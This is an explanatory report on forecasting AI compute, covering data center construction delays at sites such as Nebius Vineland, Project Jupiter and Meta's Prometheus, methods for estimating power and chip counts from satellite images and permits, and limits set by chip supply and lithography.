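Some announced dates were never realistic. Cloudburst, a developer in Texas, announced a 1.2 GW campus in February 2025, before it had secured many of its approvals, and planned to open the first 50 MW in the third quarter of 2026. Work began in November 2025, and by June 2026 the shell of the first building hadn't gone up. Knuhtsen and colleagues point out that some public forecasts had assigned all 1.2 GW to 2026. Counting the whole campus as late would exaggerate the delay, since the developer had planned to open only 50 MW by then.

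Other developers have land, customers and equipment but underestimate how long construction takes. Core Scientific was preparing a site in Denton, Texas, for CoreWeave and planned to start deliveries by mid-2025. It later promised 250 MW across its sites by the end of that year and blamed the delays on permits, weather and a redesign for Nvidia's GB200 systems. In late October 2025, satellite images still showed several buildings at Denton without chillers.

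Estimates of build time depend on what counts as the start and the finish. Sightline's 12 to 18 months is for a typical data center. Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that the largest campuses would take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of facility power. For that estimate, Epoch AI counts from visible land clearing or construction, and by default assumes that a building opens 150 days after its roof is complete, unless cooling or power is still missing.

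The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, land clearing began at the end of February 2025 and the site passed 1 GW of facility power by mid-June 2026, at most fifteen and a half months later. That is very fast for a site of this size, but up to 30% longer than projected.

Developers can shorten the wait for equipment by spending more, but they can't eliminate it. Most critical electrical equipment takes more than a year to arrive, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, and suppliers quote three to five years for one transformer component. Large cloud companies order these items before construction begins and pay in advance to hold their place in line. Newer developers with less capital are more likely to finish a building before its transformers arrive.

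### Nebius in New Jersey

In March 2025, the AI cloud company Nebius announced a data center in Vineland, New Jersey. According to Power Magazine's *AI Infrastructure Group Will Build 300-MW Data Center in New Jersey*, it would grow to as much as 300 MW, with the first capacity due as early as that summer. The builder, DataOne, had no record of building data centers in the United States. It promised 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of 2025.

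Knuhtsen and colleagues reconstructed what happened from company statements and satellite images. In June DataOne moved the first delivery to August. In September an executive said the full 50 MW building was about to be delivered, but images that month showed enough chillers for only 25 MW. DataOne delivered that half in about October, and the other half opened in January or February 2026.

The first 25 MW was therefore about three months late and the next 25 MW four or five months late. At the end of 2025, the site had about a quarter of the capacity promised for that date. By July 2026, the 100 MW stage was more than six months late, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey* still listed the site at 50 MW of IT power. Additional chillers had arrived but didn't appear to be connected.

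Building the first 50 MW took 10 or 11 months, which Knuhtsen and colleagues consider very fast for the industry. A project built that quickly can still be very late if its developer promised to finish sooner.

Power has become the main obstacle to expansion. Cleanview's *Nebius Vineland* reports that the site gets only about 5 MW from the local utility, and that its developers now plan to install 328 MW of fuel cells instead of 400 MW of gas engines. The fuel cell plant needs a state air permit. Baxtel's *DataOne* reports that the local planning board approved the expansion and the plant in August 2026, but that a month later the state fined DataOne $1.07 million over temporary gas engines it had been running.

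### The Oracle campus in New Mexico

A much longer delay has developed at Project Jupiter, a campus in southern New Mexico that Oracle and STACK Infrastructure are building for OpenAI. The original public schedule had construction starting in late 2025 and operations in late 2026. The campus was to have its own gas turbines, in two power plants.

Under federal rules, a plant that can emit more than 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year faces a longer permitting process. The developers requested limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons for the two plants. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March 2026, the regulators extended their review and ordered a public hearing. In April, Oracle (2026) replaced the plants' turbines with up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which it said would cut nitrogen oxide emissions by about 92%.

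Fuel cells still need gas, and the campus had no pipeline. The pipeline company's contract called for service to begin on August 15, 2026. But in March the state refused permission to cross its land, and in May the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission opened a full review. In response, SemiAnalysis moved its estimate for first power from 2027 to 2029. On June 10, Oracle still told investors it would begin delivering capacity in the first half of 2027.

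In August the pipeline company delayed its proposed gas pipeline for the Project Jupiter data center to February 2027, while Oracle said the project remained on schedule (KANW, *Proposed gas pipeline for Project Jupiter data center delayed to 2027*, 2026). By October Oracle was considering bringing gas in by truck (Gentin, *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter*, 2026).

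More than 4,000 people were working at the site that month, and the data center buildings were nearly complete. KRWG's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026) reported that the fuel cell plant still had no air permit and that construction on it hadn't begun. Regulators' latest modeling predicted pollutant concentrations twice as high as previously expected, and the permit hearing had moved from September to December 7.

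Forecasters now disagree by years about the timeline for Stargate New Mexico. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* puts completion at the end of 2028, with 1,750 MW of IT power. That date adds a precautionary year to the end-of-2027 completion date in a stormwater permit. SemiAnalysis's 2029 date is for first power, so completion would come later still. A forecast for December 31, 2028 would therefore include all 1,750 MW if it used Epoch AI's date and none if it used SemiAnalysis's.

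Both this campus and the one in New Jersey depend on power plants that developers are building for themselves. Patrizio reports that fewer than 10% of announced projects plan to generate some or all of their own power, but that these account for nearly half of announced capacity. If such projects are more likely to be late, a larger share of capacity than of projects will arrive late.

Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* argues that on-site power has slowed OpenAI's partners, and notes that Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which uses the grid, reached a gigawatt first. But xAI opened Colossus 2 quickly by using gas turbines. It put them just across the state line in Mississippi, which Epoch AI thinks may have sped up their approval. The time needed to get permits and a gas supply may therefore predict delays better than whether a site uses the grid.

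### Testing Epoch AI's dates

Forecasters rarely publish dates that others can check, but in November 2025 Epoch AI listed five US sites it expected to reach 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2026. Its current site estimates are for IT power instead. At Epoch's default peak PUEs, 1 GW of facility power corresponds to about 833 MW of IT power (PUE 1.2) or 714 MW (PUE 1.4).

| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW of facility power | IT power at that time (MW) | Actual or current date for 1 GW | Slip |
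|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 626 | March 2026 | about 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 239 | April to mid-June 2026 | 2–4 months |
| Fayetteville | March 2026 (borderline) | 321 | none projected | – |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 368 | January to July 2027 | 8–14 months |
| Abilene | July 2026 | 412 | November 2026 | about 4 months |

New Carlisle came closest. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists 910 MW of IT power operating from March 23, or about 1.09 GW of facility power at a PUE of 1.2. Cleanview's satellite analysis also indicates that the site passed 1 GW in March. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 at 490 MW of IT power in April and 946 MW by June 15, so it passed 1 GW of facility power between those dates.

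Oracle said in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings in Abilene, Texas, to OpenAI, with 618 MW of IT power. It gave no date for the last two. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that they opened around November 1, extrapolating from how long an earlier building took. They would bring the site to 824 MW of IT power, which is about 1.15 GW of facility power at a PUE of 1.4 but slightly under 1 GW at 1.2.

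The Fayetteville site, in Georgia, may never have been a gigawatt project. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, it reached 636 MW of IT power in June 2026 and no further growth is expected. That IT power corresponds to 0.76–0.89 GW of facility power. Two more buildings are going up on the campus, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether Microsoft will use them. Epoch AI had called the original estimate borderline. According to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time, so the shortfall could be measurement error rather than a change of plan.

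Prometheus, Meta's campus in Ohio, has slipped the most. In late August 2026 it had 471 MW of IT power, and several completed buildings were waiting for gas plants to start up. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* projects 740 MW in January 2027 and 868 MW in July 2027. The site would reach 1 GW of facility power in January at a PUE of 1.4, or in July at 1.2. The projection doesn't reach 1 GW of IT power until July 2028, so a forecaster who confused the two measures would overstate the slip by at least a year.

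Only two of the five sites had reached 1 GW by the end of July 2026, when all five were due. But together the five had 3.7–4.0 GW of facility power, counting at most 1 GW per site, or 74–80% of the 5 GW forecast. The power figure is the better one for forecasting compute, because a campus with half its buildings open can already run chips in them.

These forecasts were fairly easy because Epoch AI made them two to nine months ahead, for well-funded sites where it could already see construction. Its longer-range forecasts have had mixed results so far. It first expected Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to be fully operational in September 2027 and now expects completion in the second quarter of 2028. It forecast that the first phase of Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana would open in January 2028, and Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* still projects an opening in the first quarter of that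 year.

The record of what has opened is also partly an estimate. In June 2026, Epoch AI reported that Prometheus had reached about 760,000 H100e on May 28. After infrared drone video showed which buildings were running in August, Epoch put the site at 536,000 H100e and moved its date for reaching 760,000 to the end of November. A forecaster who checked the May forecast in June would have concluded that the site was much closer to schedule than it was.

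### Deliveries in 2026

Total deliveries support SemiAnalysis's complaint that Sightline missed a lot of construction. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data as monthly figures, shows IT power at the tracked sites rising from 7.5 GW in January 2026 to 13.3 GW in September. At the average ratio of facility to IT power in Epoch AI's data, the increase of 5.7 GW corresponds to about 7.5 GW of facility power. Sightline had found only 5 GW under construction worldwide in February, and Epoch AI's sites hold less than half of the world's AI compute. Sightline follows projects announced since 2024 and some of Epoch AI's sites are older, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

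Individual dates have slipped about as often as Sightline and SynMax predicted. At least two of Epoch AI's five sites were more than three months late, though all five belong to large companies with secured funding. Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote in June that the serious 2026 projects were continuing on schedule, which is hard to reconcile with the delay at Prometheus. SemiAnalysis may have had later dates for these sites in its private model, but outsiders can't check.

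Capacity due late in the year also seems to have fallen short. Globaia's September copy projected 17.9 GW of IT power for December 1, but Epoch AI counted 15.7 GW at the end of November. The tracked sites gained 2.4 GW in three months instead of the projected 4.6 GW, even though Epoch AI had added new sites to its list. Some of the gap comes from Globaia's method rather than from delay. Globaia fills in the months between Epoch AI's dates with a straight line, so it counts part of a building's power before the building opens.

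Not all capacity arrived late. In August, Epoch AI expected the next expansion of Colossus 2 in February 2027, but by the end of November it had raised its estimate of the site's IT power from 946 MW to 1,246 MW. Either part of the expansion opened early or the previous estimate was too low.

The claim that developers had canceled or delayed half of the year's US capacity therefore looks weak, as does the view that delays mostly affect speculative projects. For a large site already under construction, a delay of two to four months looks normal for a forecast made less than a year ahead, and a much longer one is possible if the site is waiting for its own power supply.

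### On-time shares for the portfolio

For the invented portfolio, due at the end of 2028, take illustrative shares on time of 0.8 for capacity under construction, 0.5 for capacity with permits and contracted power, and 0.1 for capacity that is only announced. Applied to the 5.1 GW that eventually opens, they give

> 2.7 × 0.8 + 1.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 2.16 + 0.90 + 0.06 ≈ 3.1 GW

The other 2.0 GW opens after 2028. The first share is close to what Epoch AI's five sites achieved by the end of July 2026, but the portfolio's sites have about two years left, so they have more time to recover from problems and to run into new ones. Sites with permits and power would have to start construction by mid-2027 to open on time if building takes 18 months, and a large campus could take longer. Projects that are only announced have almost no chance of opening on time unless they already have land and can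 be built unusually fast.

The total depends most on the sites closest to completion. Changing the share expected on time by 0.1 moves the total by 0.27 GW for capacity under construction, 0.18 GW for capacity with permits and power, and 0.06 GW for capacity that is only announced. Checking the power supply of a few advanced sites is therefore more useful than refining the odds for distant ones. If one of the three 1 GW sites under construction needed a pipeline that regulators hadn't approved, a forecaster might cut that site's share from 0.8 to 0.2, which would lower the expected total from 3.1 GW to about 2.6 GW.

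## From gigawatts to chips at a site

The invented portfolio should have about 3.1 GW of facility power by the end of 2028, but operators rarely publish how many chips a building holds. Outsiders estimate the number from cooling equipment, permits and evidence of who has bought which chips. Epoch AI has published its method in enough detail for others to repeat the calculation and see where it can go wrong.

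### Finding a site and reading its stage

Epoch AI usually learns of a site from a company announcement, a news report or another database. If it has only the county, its researchers search satellite images for cleared land and compare any new buildings with ones they already know. This is how they found an Amazon site in Madison County, Mississippi, whose buildings matched those of an Amazon data center in Indiana.

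In overhead images, rows of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and a substation distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are frequent and sharp enough to date land clearing. Counting fans requires images in which each pixel covers 30 cm or less, and these usually cost money.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the construction stages an analyst can follow: site clearing, planning of the data halls, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, installation of cooling and substations, and commissioning. It applies them to a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On April 21, 2025, the developer, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations, and the steel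 was only nearing completion in August. The report's author had also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the report isn't a fully independent assessment of the method.

Commissioning is the hardest stage to put a date on because much of the remaining work is indoors, so Epoch AI looks for indirect signs. At OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, it took the many neatly parked cars beside Building 1 in September 2025 as a sign that the building was complete. In its *Satellite explorer* in October 2026, however, it took the many cars and trucks beside three buildings in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, as a sign that commissioning was still under way, and counted none of the buildings as operating. Parked vehicles are therefore weak evidence on their own.

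An error at this stage can add whole buildings to a capacity estimate or remove them. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that four of the eight buildings at Abilene were operating. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW, the power of two buildings, was operational there. Epoch AI then halved its estimate of the site's current capacity and moved its date for the next two buildings to late May, according to its *Changelog*.

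### Counting fans and checking permits

Almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system indicates how much computing equipment a building can run. Epoch AI used specifications for hundreds of cooling products to relate capacity to the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. It then calculates

> IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
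>
> facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the system must also remove. Peak PUE is again 1.2 or 1.4 by default, depending on the operator. For example, a hypothetical building with 60 chillers that can each remove 2 MW of heat has 120 MW of cooling capacity. Dividing by a cooling overhead of 1.2 gives 100 MW of IT power, and multiplying that by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives 140 MW of facility power.

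For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the model estimates 210.5 MW of cooling capacity from seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. This is close to the roughly 212 MW implied by the water flow in the building's permit. But an accurate cooling capacity doesn't guarantee an accurate IT figure. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW of IT power for each building at the site, so the towers may have a lot of spare capacity or run well below their nominal rating.

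Product specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI has found smaller errors in practice. The model's results were 77% to 118% of the reference values it had from other sources, such as power estimates based on a known number of chips. But Epoch AI tuned the model partly on these values, so the range probably understates the error at new sites. The usual margin is a factor of 1.4, which means that a site with an estimated 100 MW of IT power has an 80% chance of a true value between 71 and 140 MW.

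The total for many sites is more reliable than the figure for one if the errors are independent. If ten sites of equal size each have this error, the total has an 80% chance of being within about 11% of the truth. Errors in a shared assumption, such as the cooling overhead, don't average out.

Permits provide a separate check. Data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the permit documents list the number of generators and the capacity of each. Total backup capacity often matches the site's peak power, but some of the largest AI data centers install much less, so estimating their power this way would give too low a figure. Permit applications for gas turbines often also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings.

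What a company installs can differ from what its permit allows. The Federation of American Scientists reports that permits were available for 15 temporary turbines at xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, but aerial photographs in April 2025 showed 35. Epoch AI calculated a range of about 200–500 MW for the same site, while the published figure was 300 MW. The local utility's disclosure of a 150 MW substation narrowed this range considerably, and images showed another substation of about the same size.

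### Abilene and Fairwater

Abilene is one of the best-documented sites. Epoch AI has six estimates of its facility power, which range from 139 to 190 MW per building, or 1.1 to 1.5 GW across eight buildings. Some come from direct reports and others from the cooling and chip models. Epoch AI chose 147 MW per building as the most trustworthy estimate, which gives 1.18 GW in total.

Later disclosures supported the corresponding IT figure. In September 2026, Oracle gave 618 MW for six buildings, exactly six times the 103 MW of IT power per building that Crusoe, which built the campus, had reported. This is good evidence for the site's power, but it doesn't test the cooling model, because Epoch AI took its 103 MW figure from Crusoe.

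Epoch AI's first estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin was much worse. It used its model for evaporative cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which it considered unrealistic for a building of that size. It later learned that the equipment was air-cooled. Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on the site, describes a closed loop with dry coolers for more than 90% of the facility. Evaporating water removes far more heat per fan than blowing air over a coil, so the cooling-tower model greatly overestimated the power. Epoch noticed this error because the estimate was implausible for the building's size, but it might have missed a smaller error.

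Estimates for the whole campus have also changed. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW by late 2027 from four buildings of around a gigawatt each, but warned that these figures were more speculative than its others. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now lists 369 MW of IT power for the first building, or about 440 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2. Lockwood's notes give 450 MW for the data center, which is consistent with this if it covers only the first building. Microsoft has redesigned the second phase as nine buildings, so the same Epoch AI page projects 2,263 MW of IT power from eleven buildings in the second quarter of 2028, or about 2.7 GW of facility power at the same PUE.

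Projected compute at Fairwater has fallen less than projected power. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the site to have about 5 million H100e. It now expects 4.5 million, about 10% less, while projected facility power has fallen by about 18%. Later buildings tend to open with better chips, which can make up for some of the lost power.

### From IT power to chips

The number of chips follows from IT power and the power each chip requires:

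> chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

For Nvidia's GB200 systems, the server overhead of 1.53 and the IT overhead of 1.14 multiply to about 1.74. A B200 chip in these systems draws up to 1,200 W, so each one needs 1,200 × 1.74 = 2,088 W of IT power.

Crusoe's figures for Abilene are consistent with these overheads. Crusoe disclosed 50,000 chips per building from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. At 2,088 W each, they would need 104 MW, almost the same as the 103 MW that Crusoe reported.

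Compute then follows from each chip's peak 8-bit performance:

> H100e = number of chips × 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

A B200 performs about 5 × 10^15 such operations per second, or about 2.5 H100e. SemiAnalysis estimates that Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, performs roughly 3.5 times as well as GB200, and dividing Nvidia's published figure for Rubin by 3.5 gives the same B200 value.

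Misreading chip specifications or chip counts can double a compute estimate. Nvidia often quotes chip speeds "with sparsity," a technique that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. These speeds are double the rate that applies to most training. Chip counts can be ambiguous because one GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 chips. Epoch AI finds that people who write "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 B200s, so a forecaster who reads this as 50,000 superchips will usually count twice as much compute as there is.

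### Inferring the type of chip

Satellite images can't show which chips are inside a data center. When the chips haven't been disclosed, Epoch AI infers them from the site's owner and opening date, using its estimates of the chips each company has acquired. For example, it would assume B200s in a Microsoft data center that opened in the second quarter of 2025, and a mix of two generations of TPUs, Google's own chips, in a Google data center that opened in early 2026.

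Inferring which chips a site uses can matter more than estimating its power. In late 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* put Huawei's Wuhu site in China at about 270 H100e per megawatt of IT power and Anthropic's Lake Mariner site, which uses Google's TPU v7, at about 1,400. On November 6, Epoch AI had cut its compute estimate for Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e after revising the site's chip types, although its power estimate changed by only 1%.

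The owner matters for the same reason. In July, Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* assumed that the campus would use Rubin chips in its first phase and the later Rubin Ultra in its second. With 1,133 MW of IT power, that gave 3.5 million H100e. The power estimate had some support, because the first phase matched a 616 MW request to the grid operator. In October, Epoch AI identified Meta as the likely owner, assumed older B300s in place of some of the Rubin chips, and cut its projection from 3.7 to 2.3 million H100e. It described the identification as speculative, so the projection could change again.

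The effect of chip generations is clearest at Google's Omaha site, where Epoch AI lists all five buildings at the same IT power, 79 MW.

| Building | Opening | H100e added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 401,000 |

The last building would have ten times the compute of the first. But buildings 4 and 5 hadn't started construction in May 2026, and the projections assume very rapid improvement in chips. The energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At that rate, a building that opened in July 2028 would have about twice the compute of Building 3, or about 220,000 H100e. A new generation of chips can beat that trend, but the projected 401,000 H100e depends on one doing so.

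### What the method misses

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images reveal little about how many chips a data center holds, what type they are or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists replied that images are still useful for verifying construction and making broad estimates of capacity. The revisions at Wuhu and Cedar Rapids support both positions, since the power figures changed much less than the compute figures.

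Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover some buildings, including Amazon's standard design, which has no visible fans. Future phases are also hard to estimate, because without permits an analyst may have little more than cleared land to go on. For example, Epoch AI expects a fourth and fifth building at Omaha based on cleared land there.

Images may also not show whether a building is for AI. Epoch AI cut its projection for Meta's Prometheus campus from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e after an industry expert explained that one building wasn't for AI and that five others weren't the ones Meta had refitted with H100s. Images don't show who rents the chips or each tenant's share either, and cloud companies often keep those arrangements secret.

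A building's fans indicate how much heat it can remove, not how much it is producing. SynMax flew a thermal drone over Fairwater in August 2026, two months after Microsoft announced that the first facility was fully operational. Only sections of the cooling array were warm, and SynMax concluded that the array was under partial or increasing load. All the chips may have been in place, so this isn't a reason to cut the installed total, but it means that drone images of a working site can't confirm its full capacity.

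Companies don't always specify whether an announced power figure is facility power or IT power. The developer Vantage gives 1.4 GW for its campus in Shackelford County, Texas. That figure is IT power, and Epoch AI estimates the campus's facility power at about 2 GW. A forecaster who mistook the 1.4 GW for facility power and divided it by a peak PUE of 1.4 would get 1 GW of IT power and undercount the chips by almost 30%.

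### The portfolio in chips

Across the sites that Epoch AI covers, facility power is about 1.3 times IT power. Using this ratio for the invented portfolio gives

> 3.1 GW ÷ 1.3 ≈ 2.4 GW of IT power
>
> 2.4 GW ÷ (1,200 W × 1.74) ≈ 1.15 million B200 chips
>
> 1.15 million × 2.5 ≈ 2.9 million H100e

But operators are unlikely to fill buildings that open in 2027 and 2028 with B200s. Nvidia's product page for the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack lists 17.5 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second for each Rubin chip, or 8.8 H100e. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia enterprise GPU and CPU roadmaps* gives 3,600 W for Rubin Ultra, which has four processor dies, so a Rubin chip, which has two, should need about 1,800 W. 2.4 GW can then power about 770,000 Rubin chips, or 6.8 million H100e, if the overhead is still 1.74.

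For Rubin Ultra, the calculation can start from a whole rack. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW* reported 5 × 10^18 8-bit operations per second per rack for training, equal to about 2,500 H100e. The 600 kW already includes the servers, so multiplying it by the IT overhead of 1.14 gives the 684 kW each rack needs. The portfolio could then power about 3,500 racks, or 8.9 million H100e in total.

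| Chip | H100e per MW of IT power | Discounted portfolio, 3.1 GW (million H100e) | Full portfolio, 10 GW (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 1,210 | 2.9 | 9.3 |
| Rubin | 2,820 | 6.8 | 21.7 |
| Rubin Ultra | 3,690 | 8.9 | 28.4 |

These totals are illustrative and assume that every building holds the same chip. Replacing B200s with Rubin multiplies compute by 2.3. The discount for projects that never open, from 10 GW to 5.1 GW, divides it by 2.0, and the discount for delays, from 5.1 GW to 3.1 GW, divides it by 1.6. Switching to Rubin therefore outweighs either discount alone, but not both together, which divide compute by 3.2. Rubin Ultra multiplies compute by 3.1, which gives the discounted portfolio almost as much compute as the full 10 GW would have with B200s. A forecaster who discounts the buildings but assumes today's chips could therefore end up further from the truth than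 one who assumes today's chips and applies no discount.

Rubin Ultra may arrive too late for most of these buildings. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) reported that analysts expected the rack to slip because of problems with a circuit board, and that Nvidia had dropped a stopgap design after customers objected. Nvidia replied that its roadmap was intact. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin machines, but *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) noted that he didn't address the reported delay. Even if the rack ships in 2028, it could fill only part of the capacity that opens by the end of that year, so Rubin is the safer assumption.

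The Rubin estimate is also uncertain. Nvidia claims that a 100 MW site built to its design can hold 40,000 Rubin chips, or 2,500 W per chip, compared with 3,132 W in the calculation above. If the 100 MW is IT power, the portfolio would have 8.5 million H100e instead of 6.8 million. Epoch AI projected 325,400 Rubin chips at Cedar Rapids before its October revision. Assuming the site's power was still 1,133 MW, that is about 3,500 W per chip, and the portfolio would have 6.1 million H100e.

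Most of Rubin's advantage also depends on training with 8-bit numbers. Chips are usually twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but Rubin is more than four times as fast. Nvidia lists 4 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second for Rubin, about four times an H100's rate. If a B200's 16-bit speed is half its 8-bit speed, Rubin performs only about 7% more 16-bit operations per watt than a B200. Measured by 16-bit operations, the portfolio would have the equivalent of 3.1 million H100s with Rubin and 2.9 million with B200s. To the best of Epoch AI's knowledge, most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers, so the larger 8-bit gain is probably the relevant one.

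A real portfolio would have a mix of chips, because the first buildings to open would get older ones. Each 10% of the 2.4 GW that goes to B200s instead of Rubin lowers the total by about 0.4 million H100e. With B200s in a third of the IT power and Rubin in the rest, the total would be about 5.5 million H100e.

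## Limits set by chip supply and by money

The illustrative portfolio reaches 5.5 million H100e only if its owner can get enough chips to fill every building that opens, and enough money to pay for them. Across the whole industry, the compute operating on a given date is the smallest of three amounts:

> installed compute = min(chips that powered buildings can hold, chips delivered in time, chips that buyers can finance)

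Chip supply sets a cap on usable capacity, so a forecaster shouldn't multiply it by the other discounts. If buildings have room for 6 million H100e and chipmakers can deliver 8 million, chip supply doesn't reduce the total. If chipmakers can deliver only 5 million, the total is 5 million, and further construction delays don't lower it unless they cut building capacity below 5 million.

Taking the lower of the average forecasts for data center capacity and chip supply gives too high a total. Suppose data centers are equally likely to have room for 4 million or 8 million H100e, and chipmakers are equally likely to deliver 4 million or 8 million. Both averages are 6 million. But the industry can install 8 million only if both amounts turn out high, and otherwise it can install only 4 million. If the two amounts are independent, the chance that both are high is one in four, so the expected amount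 installed is 5 million.

### Chip production in the AI 2027 forecast

In his forecast for AI 2027, Dean expected chip production, measured by area, to grow 1.65x a year and performance per unit of area to grow 1.35x a year. Multiplying these gives about 2.2x a year, and he used 2.25x.

An AI chip needs a processor cut from a silicon wafer, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to supply it with data, and advanced packaging to connect the two. The scarcest of these limits how many chips can be made. Dean expected wafers to be plentiful through 2027. In 2023 AI chips used at most 3% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of them. He calculated that even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40% of those lines by 2027.

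Packaging and memory looked tighter. TSMC planned to expand its packaging capacity 1.6x a year through 2026, and SK Hynix, the largest HBM maker, projected similar growth in demand. Both capacities had grown about 2.5x in 2024, so Dean expected suppliers to beat these plans and double their output each year. He then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to package and need taller stacks of memory, which leaves growth of about 1.65x a year.

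| Dean's forecast | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip area produced (millions of H100-sized chips) | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Performance per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Compute produced (million H100e) | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Total stock at year end (million H100e) | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Data center power (GW) | 9 | 15 | 29 | 62 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the third, apart from rounding. For 2027, Dean used a performance per unit of area of 2.4 instead of the historical trend's 2.2, because he expected leading AI companies to automate some chip design by then. At 2.2, production in 2027 would be 55 million H100e instead of 60 million.

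### Checking the forecast against 2025

Dean's forecast of 18 million H100e for the end of 2025 was about 10% below Epoch AI's later estimate of roughly 20 million sold. The forecast was this close partly by luck, because two errors nearly cancelled out. Dean started from 8.5 million and expected the world's stock to roughly double during 2025, whereas Epoch AI estimates that it tripled, which implies a stock of about 7 million at the start of the year. The forecast's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that 2.25x is the right growth rate. Total computing capacity has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's chip sales data.

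Dean's power figures for 2025 look too low. He allowed 750 W of data center power per H100e. With the overheads used for the portfolio, a B200 needs 835 W of IT power per H100e, or nearly 1,100 W of facility power, and an H100 needs about 1,600 W. If each type supplied half of the compute, 20 million H100e would need about 27 GW, and 16 million would need about 21 GW. Dean's table has 15 GW for 2025, while Europe 2031's compute forecast, a later projection for a scenario about Europe, starts from about 30 GW at the beginning of 2026. Using Dean's 2025 figure to convert gigawatts into chips would overestimate compute by a factor of 1.5 to 2. His 2027 figure of 550 W would instead underestimate compute from Rubin, which needs about 460 W of facility power per H100e.

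### Lithography after 2027

Dean expected wafers to become the limit on chip production after 2027 and to slow its growth from 1.65x to about 1.25x a year. Europe 2031 attributes the slowdown mainly to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. It forecasts that annual growth in AI capacity will fall from about 2.2x today to 1.25x by 2031, which would bring global capacity to about 370 GW that year.

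The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, had forecast 435 GW by 2030. That total was hard to reconcile with Dean's own warning about wafers. His table adds 33 GW of data center power in 2027. If annual additions then grew 1.25x a year and chips kept drawing the same power per unit area, total capacity would reach only about 220 GW by 2030. Reaching 435 GW would require chips made after 2027 to draw about 2.4 times as much power per unit area.

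Europe 2031 tested its lower total by calculating how many chips EUV machines could produce. Building on an estimate by the chip researcher Dylan Patel, it assumed about 700 machines by 2031, which could in theory make chips for 780–870 GW of AI capacity from 2026 onward. If half of this production goes to AI, it would supply 390–430 GW, slightly more than the forecast requires.

The main question is how much of the world's EUV capacity AI can take. Starting from 30 GW, the forecast requires about 340 GW of new chips, or 39–44% of what all the machines could make, not counting replacements for old chips. *The Binding Constraint* (Haubert, 2026) reports an estimate by the energy analytics firm Enverus that AI used only 20–25% of the world's EUV capacity in 2025 and will use only about 30% by 2030, because makers of phones, computers and other products have already reserved most of the advanced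 production lines. At a constant 30%, the machines in Europe 2031's calculation could supply 234–261 GW of new chips.

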